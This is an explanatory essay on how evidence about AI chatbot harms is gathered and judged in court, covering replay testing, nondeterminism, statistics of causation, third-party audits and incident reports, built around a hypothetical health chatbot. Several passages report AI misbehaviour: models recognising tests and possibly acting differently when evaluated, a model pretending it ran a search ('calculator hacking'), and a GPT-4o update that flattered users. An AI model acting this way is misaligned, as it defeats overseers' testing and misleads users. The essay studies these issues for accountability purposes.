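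In a replay test, the tester gives the chatbot the conversation through the patient's last message and generates the next reply several hundred times. Asking the chatbot to explain its advice can't replace this test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats that as a different operation because the model would be inventing a reason after the fact.

The tester can also change one feature of the input at a time. The patient had mentioned his blood thinner in a chat weeks earlier, so the tester could move that remark into the conversation about painkillers and repeat the test. If the dangerous answer becomes rare, the model can recognise the drug interaction, and the likely fault is in how the provider carries information over from earlier chats. Removing the clinic's added instructions would show whether they contributed, which is useful if the provider and the clinic blame each other.

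To compare versions, the tester runs the same conversations through the version in use and an earlier or repaired one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay", in which the second model receives the same search results and other tool outputs as the first. This leaves the model as the only difference, whereas a replay against live systems may come out differently because those systems now return different results. But if the second model makes a different request, such as looking up another drug, the tester has no recorded result to give it.

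Long conversations are harder to replay. Williams and colleagues keep the earlier turns fixed and regenerate only the next reply, which works for a single bad answer. If the harm built up over dozens of turns, the second version has to continue from text the first version wrote, even though it might never have led the user to that point. The tester could instead regenerate the whole conversation with another model playing the user, but an opponent would object that the real user might have written something else.

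### What the provider has to preserve

The text of the chat is not enough for a valid replay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that investigators need to reconstruct an incident, most of which also apply to chatbots.

| What to keep | What it helps to settle in the example |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produced) | Is the expert testing the model that answered on day 150? |
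| System prompt | Did the provider's or the clinic's instructions encourage advice about drugs? |
| Settings, such as randomness and reasoning | How much do the answers vary? |
| Tools and their outputs | Was a drug database unavailable or out of date? |
| Memory | Did the model receive the earlier remark about the blood thinner? |
| Filters | Was the filter that should have blocked the answer running? |

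Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how long it lasts. The complete text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, is usually lost with the request unless somebody logs it. Weights last much longer, but an injured person can rarely get access to them. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which examines the agent software OpenClaw, warns that the system prompt in use at the time may never have been stored, so investigators may have to reconstruct it from logs and dated backups.

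The expert also has to prove which version he is testing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an answer and the exact model and configuration that produced it. No standard method for this exists yet. The testing software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name that the tester requested and the name that the provider reported. That is sensible, but the tester still has to trust that the provider reported the name correctly.

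A court order to keep logs preserves a system's answers but not the model that produced them, so it is not enough for a replay. In May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs for a copyright case, and another judge refused to reconsider the order in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. Wang ended the duty in October, with a few exceptions, according to Mashable's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025). The EU's limits on altering a system after a serious incident do not require keeping a copy of it either. A claimant who wants a replay should therefore ask early for the weights, prompts and settings as well as the logs.

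### Why the same conversation gives different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, but its answers can still vary.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to how busy the server is. The server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which token the model picks and therefore everything after it. The lab's researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers,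 according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of chips also affect the answers.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, does not remove these rounding differences. Engineers can remove them with special software, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slowed the system by about 34% on average. Few commercial services are likely to accept that slowdown.

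In a lawsuit, the tester seldom needs to reproduce the original output exactly, because the log already proves what the chatbot wrote on day 150. The tester replays the chat to measure how often the chatbot writes such things, and so should use the same settings as the patient's chat. At temperature zero, nearly every run would give the same answer, which could hide a fault that normally appears in one reply out of 70.

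### How closely replays match real use

Williams and colleagues checked their replays against live traffic. One fault in GPT-5.4, "calculator hacking", was 21 times as common as they had forecast. In this fault, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model, they found that most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the live service, not from the use of older conversations. With a perfect copy of the live set-up, the largest error across 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. A provider that relies on a low rate of misbehaviour in replays should therefore first show that its set-up reproduces rates already known from live use.

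Outsiders usually test a model through its API, the connection programmers use, where it may behave quite differently from what users see. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half in the ordinary chat window. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction.

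They also compared results for ChatGPT-5's API from August and October 2025, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by roughly ten to one, and in October the ratio was about the reverse, although the model's name had not changed. The sample is small and a language model did the grading, but the reversal is very large. An expert who tests a model with the same name two months after an injury could badly underestimate or overestimate how harmful the model was at the time.

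Testing a system in only one setting can also miss a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave two small models extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A provider that tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money has therefore not tested the version its patients use. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause similar drift.

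### Models that recognise tests

A test may also understate the danger if the model recognises it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how reliably it rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Anthropic reports that its model Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish tests from real use internally.

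Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, adjusting this awareness inside the model changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a model acted covertly. A third found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. A claimant therefore cannot assume that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, but a provider needs more than good scores to rule that out.

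Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replays. But when Li and colleagues used a different model to regenerate up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the original model's style still affected how test-like the transcripts seemed. An expert should therefore change as little of the patient's conversation as possible.

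### Three bad answers in 200

Suppose the expert has working copies of both versions and replays the patient's conversation 200 times in each. The updated version gives the dangerous advice three times and the old one never does. This looks damning, but it could easily be chance. If both versions were equally dangerous, the probability that all three bad answers would come from the new one is:

(200 × 199 × 198) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398) ≈ 0.12

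This calculation is Fisher's exact test. It is one-sided because the question is only whether the new version is worse. The result, called a p-value, is well above the usual 5% threshold.

The old version gave no dangerous answers in 200 runs, but this does not rule out a true rate as high as the one observed in the new version. If the old version's true rate is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% only when r reaches about 1.5%.

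Running each version 2,000 times would give a much clearer answer, though it might not favour the patient. The table shows some possible results.

| New version | Old version | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0.12 |
| 30 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | less than one in a billion |
| 30 of 2,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 0.001 |
| 30 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 0.10 |

If the old version still gave no dangerous answers in 2,000 runs, its true rate would probably be below 0.15%. The outcome in the last row is also quite possible, because a version with a 1% fault rate has about a 13% chance of giving no dangerous answers in 200 runs.

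A civil court does not have to adopt the 5% threshold, since the claimant only has to show that the update was more likely than not to blame. A p-value of 0.12 means that if the update made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12% of the time. It does not mean there is an 88% chance that the update was to blame. To judge that, the court also needs the other evidence, such as the alarm on day 130 and the list of what the update changed. If the provider's expert calls the difference "not significant", that does not show that the two versions are equally safe. Replaying a text chat costs little, so a judge might well ask why a party with access to both versions stopped at 200 runs.

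As with alarms, both sides should agree on the procedure in advance, including the number of runs and the definition of a dangerous answer. Kaplan also recommends first comparing two samples from the same version to see how much they differ by chance.

Repeating one conversation more times does not show how the chatbot treats other patients. Kaplan asks each test question in six different wordings but counts them as one unit in the statistics, because the answers tend to agree. Likewise, 2,000 replays of the patient's chat are evidence about only that chat. To prove that the chatbot endangers people on blood thinners in general, the expert needs to test many different conversations.

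### An earlier version as a safer alternative

In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An earlier version of the chatbot is unusually good evidence of this, because it has already served the same patients at a known cost. The provider will probably reply that the earlier version was worse in other ways. A chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice about painkillers by refusing to discuss them, but this also makes it less helpful. The expert should therefore also compare the versions on a broad set of ordinary questions.

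OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An update released on 24 and 25 April had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

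The A/B test mainly measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

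After two days of user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, users had used three configurations: the update with its original prompt, the update with a revised prompt, and the restored version. Someone harmed that weekend would need to know the exact hour to retest the right configuration. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to explain known limitations in its release notes.

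In a lawsuit, the testers' doubts would be some evidence that OpenAI had notice of a problem, but only a vague one. If the court admits evidence of a later repair, the rollback would prove that OpenAI could restore an earlier version in about a day. But neither post gives rates of harmful replies for the two versions, so a claimant could not use the posts to show how much safer the earlier version was. The rollback had evidently not made the model safe, because in October Kirgis and colleagues still found about three times as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5 when they tested both in the chat window.

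### From the system to the injured person

A claimant who has shown that an update made dangerous answers more common still has to connect it to his own injury. Epidemiologists use the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among the exposed that exceeds what would have occurred anyway:

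attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The same formula works for answers. If the update raises the rate of dangerous answers from 0.5% to 1.5%, RR is 3 and the fraction is 67%, so two out of three dangerous answers from the new version are more than the old rate would have produced.

When RR is 2, the fraction is 50%, so some American courts require evidence that the risk more than doubled when a claimant relies on statistics to prove causation. The Ninth Circuit took this view in 1995 in *Daubert*, a case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar one in *Havner* in 1997. The New Jersey Supreme Court, in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), treated a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among others. That approach seems better for chatbot cases, because a claimant may have strong evidence of his own, such as the chat log and a receipt for ibuprofen.

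The formula fits a chatbot imperfectly, because each reply involves chance. The patient could argue that the old version would have given him the bad advice only 0.5% of the time, so he would have had a 99.5% chance of being safe without the update. But he could make the same argument even if the update had added no risk. If both versions gave the advice 1.5% of the time, the old one would still probably not have given it to him. The attributable fraction avoids this problem by counting only the increase in risk.

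A large rise in bad answers may also cause only a small rise in injuries. Suppose a million people on blood thinners ask the chatbot about painkillers, and the update adds 10,000 dangerous answers. If one in five people who get those answers takes ibuprofen as a result, that is 2,000 people. Suppose 10 in 10,000 patients would have had a serious bleed in that period anyway, and ibuprofen raises this to 25 in 10,000. The update then causes about three extra bleeds, on top of the roughly 1,000 that would have happened without it. Although dangerous answers have tripled, serious bleeds have risen by only 0.3%, which researchers would almost certainly not detect in hospital statistics.

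The patient's case is much stronger than this average because he can prove that he received the advice and followed it. The right comparison is with patients on blood thinners who took no ibuprofen. That comparison gives a relative risk of 2.5 and an attributable fraction of 60%, so the ibuprofen probably caused his bleeding.

If he blames the update, however, he also has to show that the update caused the bad answer, for which the fraction was 67%. If the two links are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.67 × 0.60, or about 40%, which is not enough. His case is stronger if he argues that the chatbot was defective because it gave such advice at all. The chatbot is then compared with one that would have asked about his other medicines, and the 60% is enough if he would not have taken ibuprofen without the advice.

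## Audits by outsiders

A court may distrust tests that a provider ran on its own chatbot, and an injured patient can rarely run equivalent tests. An audit by an outsider can help either side, depending on what the auditor could see and who hired them.

### What the auditor can see

Most people who examine AI models from outside have only an ordinary user's access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. A few get early versions or internal documents. In the health chatbot example, each kind of access would support a different part of the patient's claim.

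| Access | What the auditor can do | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask about painkillers and record the answers | The fault exists, and outsiders could find it | What the chatbot told this patient |
| Simulated users | Hold long chats as invented patients with different illnesses | The chatbot is unsafe for a particular group | Whether real patients write such things |
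| Logs | Read and count real conversations | How often the fault occurred, and what the patient read | Why the chatbot gave that answer |
| Model internals | Run the exact version, alter it and compare it with others | Which change caused the fault, and whether a safer design was possible | What the staff knew |
| Company documents and interviews | Trace complaints, alarms and decisions | Notice and carelessness | How the chatbot behaves in practice |

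Public access to a system can help prove that its provider had notice of a fault. If a researcher had published the ibuprofen fault on day 110, the provider could hardly claim on day 150 that nobody could have known of it. Logs and company documents are the best evidence of negligence, but few outside auditors see them.

### Who hires the auditor

Under New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's law on large platforms, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to illustrate the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. They propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors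 and AI companies.

Government auditors and academics don't need the company's fees, though they may need its goodwill to get access. An expert hired by the patient is biased toward the patient, and the provider's lawyers will cross-examine him about it.

An audit that the company paid for is most convincing when it goes against the company. American hearsay rules also favour using it against the company. A company that offers a clean report to prove that its product was safe usually has to call the auditor to testify. A claimant who offers a critical report only to prove that the company received a warning on a certain date avoids the hearsay problem, because the warning matters whether or not it was correct.

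### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

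The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

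For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool qualifies. Some may have used no tool, and others may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

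Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios.

The reported ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people in the example had not given their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data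 resembled the others.

Some auditors used invented data, including scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, as the law allows, so an employer could publish an audit that included none of its own decisions. The reports often didn't give the tool's version number, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. A rejected applicant who sues, as in the case against the software company Workday, could therefore find that the relevant audit has disappeared or describes other employers' candidates.

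In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's complaint line, and rechecked 32 companies whose audits DCWP had already reviewed, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing.

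DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to investigate all the possible violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account, written for employers, is much the same.

The review probably understates the problem. Its 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so it left out employers that had published nothing. The 17 possible violations concern matters such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data, and do not prove that any tool discriminated. Wright and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody could tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, and the later studies do not settle the question.

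### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services, as a search engine, in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT has not yet had its first yearly audit because these duties begin four months after a service joins the list.

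According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 18 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion in the first round of audits, in 2024, and 19 of 21 did in the second. One failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, so the results for individual duties are more informative. KPMG (2026) found that the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while the share of fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments.

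The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The three percentages from KPMG, one of the firms that audit the platforms, add up to 100 in both years, so they apparently leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor stops giving conclusions on a platform's worst areas, the share of negative results falls even though the platform has not improved.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes something similar at X. Albert read all 19 first-round reports on the duty to assess and reduce risks to society, such as risks to public health. The auditors had mostly checked whether the platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. An industry group of large audit firms had advised its members that they should often give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform's compliance with it. Four platforms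 received no opinion on these risk duties for that reason. The group argued that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen, but Albert believes the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this advice and was the only one to give negative conclusions on the risk duties. One of the gaps was that X never produced a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, which it had told FTI it had. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, but for breaching transparency duties.

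Someone suing X would find FTI's report more useful than most of the positive ones, because it is a warning with a known date from an auditor that X chose. But the report mainly shows that X failed to assess certain risks properly. The claimant would still have to prove that one of those risks caused the injury.

A third round of reports came out in late 2026. They are long and legalistic, so *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a public library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the page. A claimant's lawyer could use it to look for earlier warnings about the risk at issue.

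### Proposals and trials for AI systems

Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to go much deeper than the platform audits. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At the second, which they recommend that leading companies reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

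An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between full audits. In the chatbot example, an audit from day 60 would have lapsed with the update on day 100, and nobody could have cited it on day 150 as proof of safety.

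The proposal covers companies that develop the most capable models, not those that only build products on them. The health chatbot's provider would therefore need a separate audit. Brundage and colleagues consider such an audit fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against AI risks, and these organisations would gain business if audits became common.

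Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a more modest method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to users, collects data and documents, and grades each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A system gets the lowest overall grade if its owner gives the assessor too little access to judge it. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise avoid criticism by withholding its records.

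The researchers tested the method on two tools, interviewing four people about a company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The interviews uncovered problems. One designer of the tagging tool described "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing tool could not find out how it affected the people who needed housing. Six experts reviewed the method and most found it thorough, but one could not imagine any organisation he had worked with agreeing to such an assessment.

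The trial is weak evidence that the method would work on a released product. The company had already withdrawn the tagging tool, and the housing tool was still in testing. Kim and colleagues did not examine data or performance records, so they tested the interviews much more than the part of the method that deals with results. The accounting firm PwC, which could sell such assessments, sponsored the research centre that helped fund the work.

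Vadlamani and colleagues suggest treating an audit as continuous statistical monitoring, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a system breaks a defined limit. Their position paper does not include a trial, and they acknowledge that defining the limit is hard. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. An auditor could therefore have passed or failed COMPAS depending on which standard they chose.

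Auditors of a health chatbot would also have to choose a limit for how often it may recommend a dangerous drug combination, since none is generally accepted. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable models. For now, a "pass" means little unless the auditor reports what counted as a failure.

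### Protecting independent testers

Researchers who test a chatbot without the provider's permission take a legal risk. Some safety tests require attempts to get around safeguards, which providers' terms of use often forbid, and a provider can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms. Researchers may also worry about laws on computer misuse and copyright. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the platform for critical reports. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but the group had already had to pay for its defence.

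*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on how software companies handle security bugs. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Providers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not just security ones, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass the reports on to other companies, since a flaw in one model often appears in others.

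Such a report would be excellent evidence of notice, because it would record the date, the system and the steps to reproduce the fault. It would also give an expert a starting point for a replay test. If the centre sent ten other providers a report about one chatbot's advice on ibuprofen, each would have a reason to check its own chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection for good-faith testers, but only for those who follow established practices, so that victims of a careless test still have someone to sue. Legal protection for companies that audit themselves, by contrast, would limit claims by the people their products injure.

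In the EU, vetted researchers can also apply for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines, under detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025. Once the duties apply to ChatGPT, researchers may be able to use this route to study risks that its public interface does not reveal.

### Whether a clean audit shows reasonable care

The argument is most persuasive for a deployer. Suppose that before offering the chatbot to patients, the clinic chain hires a competent, independent auditor, who tests it thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. The clinic has no AI experts, so it is hard to see what more a reasonable clinic would do. English law has long accepted similar reasoning. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift fell and injured a visitor, but the building's owner was not liable in negligence because he had relied on competent engineers to maintain the lift.

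Brundage and colleagues say that an audit lets a provider document reasonable care before any harm occurs, while standards for AI are still unsettled. That record partly protects the provider from hindsight, because a jury that knows about an injury may think the danger was more obvious than it was. Outside testers also find problems that staff miss. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in new models that the developers fixed before release.

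A provider usually knows more than its auditor. An audit done before the update on day 100 cannot excuse the provider for doing nothing after the alarm on day 130. Even an audit on day 140 would do little to excuse the provider if it had not told the auditor about the alarm.

An audit's scope also limits what it can show. New York's bias audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they are no defence against a claim that a tool rejects older applicants. A health chatbot may pass an audit of its privacy controls and still give dangerous advice about drugs. An auditor who tests only a few hundred conversations may miss a rare fault.

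A court should also ask whether the company has another, less favourable report. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing bias audits. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it might publish a clean audit while keeping a critical review of that audit confidential. American courts generally don't let a party use part of a privileged report and hide the rest, though a separate review may stay confidential.

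Ignoring an audit's findings hurts a company's defence more than having no audit, because the audit proves that the company was warned. X could argue that the Commission might interpret X's duties differently from how FTI did, but a provider that ignored an auditor's finding about ibuprofen and blood thinners would have no comparable excuse.

Connecticut's rule on automated hiring tools is a reasonable compromise. From October 2027, employers there cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts can then give an audit anywhere from almost no weight to considerable weight, depending on how thorough and recent it is.

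Under strict liability, a clean audit can still be evidence that the chatbot was not defective. In the EU, an audit with deep access might also support the development-risk defence by showing that even experts could not find the fault. But the defence would probably fail if an independent researcher had already found the fault using methods open to everyone.

### When the auditor is liable

If a careless audit misses a dangerous fault, the provider can usually sue the auditor for breach of contract. A patient harmed by the fault has no contract with the auditor, so he has to show that the auditor owed him a duty of care.

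Precedents from financial auditing mostly go against third parties who relied on an audit and sue the auditor for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that the auditors had carelessly certified. Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for negligence, because a single mistake could then expose them to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. They could still be liable for fraud. The House of Lords took a similar view in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), where an investor had bought shares in a company whose accounts overstated its profits.

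Courts have been more willing to protect people who suffer physical injury than people who lose money, as those investors and lenders had. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built aircraft crashed, and the English Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had approved it for flight owed him a duty of care. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The patient's position is closer to that of the passenger or the shoe buyer than to an investor's, particularly if the clinic advertised the audit and he relied on it.

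The closest precedent for AI is the litigation over breast implants that the French manufacturer PIP secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, as EU law required before PIP could sell them. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. National law determines whether patients can then claim compensation.

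Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient in that case, lost in the German courts, which found no breach of duty. But in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in another PIP case that the rules on certifiers exist partly to protect patients, so a certifier that breaks them can be liable for patients' injuries. It sent that case back to a lower court to examine the facts. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

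These rulings could apply quite directly to a chatbot that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification. They suggest that an auditor who reasonably relied on the provider's documents, with no sign of trouble, would often escape liability. An auditor who had seen the alarm of day 130 and still approved the chatbot on day 140 would be much more likely to be liable for the patient's injury ten days later. The auditor's contract with the provider may cap the damages the provider can claim, but that cap would not normally bind the patient, who never agreed to it.

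## Incident reports and recalls

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas auditors can look for faults before anyone gets hurt. Regulators, researchers and some providers publish these reports, so an injured person can often read them without a court order. A dated report can prove that a company had heard of a danger, but it is weak evidence of how common the danger is.

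### How an event becomes a report

The patient who bled after taking ibuprofen appears in incident records only if several people act. He or his doctor has to suspect the painkiller, remember that a chatbot recommended it, and tell someone who keeps records. A doctor treating a bleed has no reason to ask who or what recommended the drug. If the complaint does reach the provider, an employee has to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on and whether the chatbot had anything to do with it. Most events probably go unrecorded, minor ones more often than deaths.

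Some incident collections, such as the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, depend on published accounts. The database groups these accounts by event. Its entry on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 includes both companies' statements and news stories. An event that no journalist or company writes about is unlikely to appear there.

Other collections also include harms that have not happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles into incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), covers a company's warning about its own future products. Counting every entry as an accident would therefore overstate the number of accidents.

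### Two chatbots with 20 reports each

People don't file reports when a conversation goes well, so a list of incidents doesn't show how many times a system was used. Without that number, a reader can't turn a count of incidents into a rate. If two health chatbots each drew 20 reports of dangerous advice about medicines in a year, for example, the counts alone wouldn't show which one had more reports per use.

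| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 20 |
| Conversations about medicines | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 20 | 2 |
| Share of dangerous answers that someone reports | 10% | 1% |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations | 200 | 200 |

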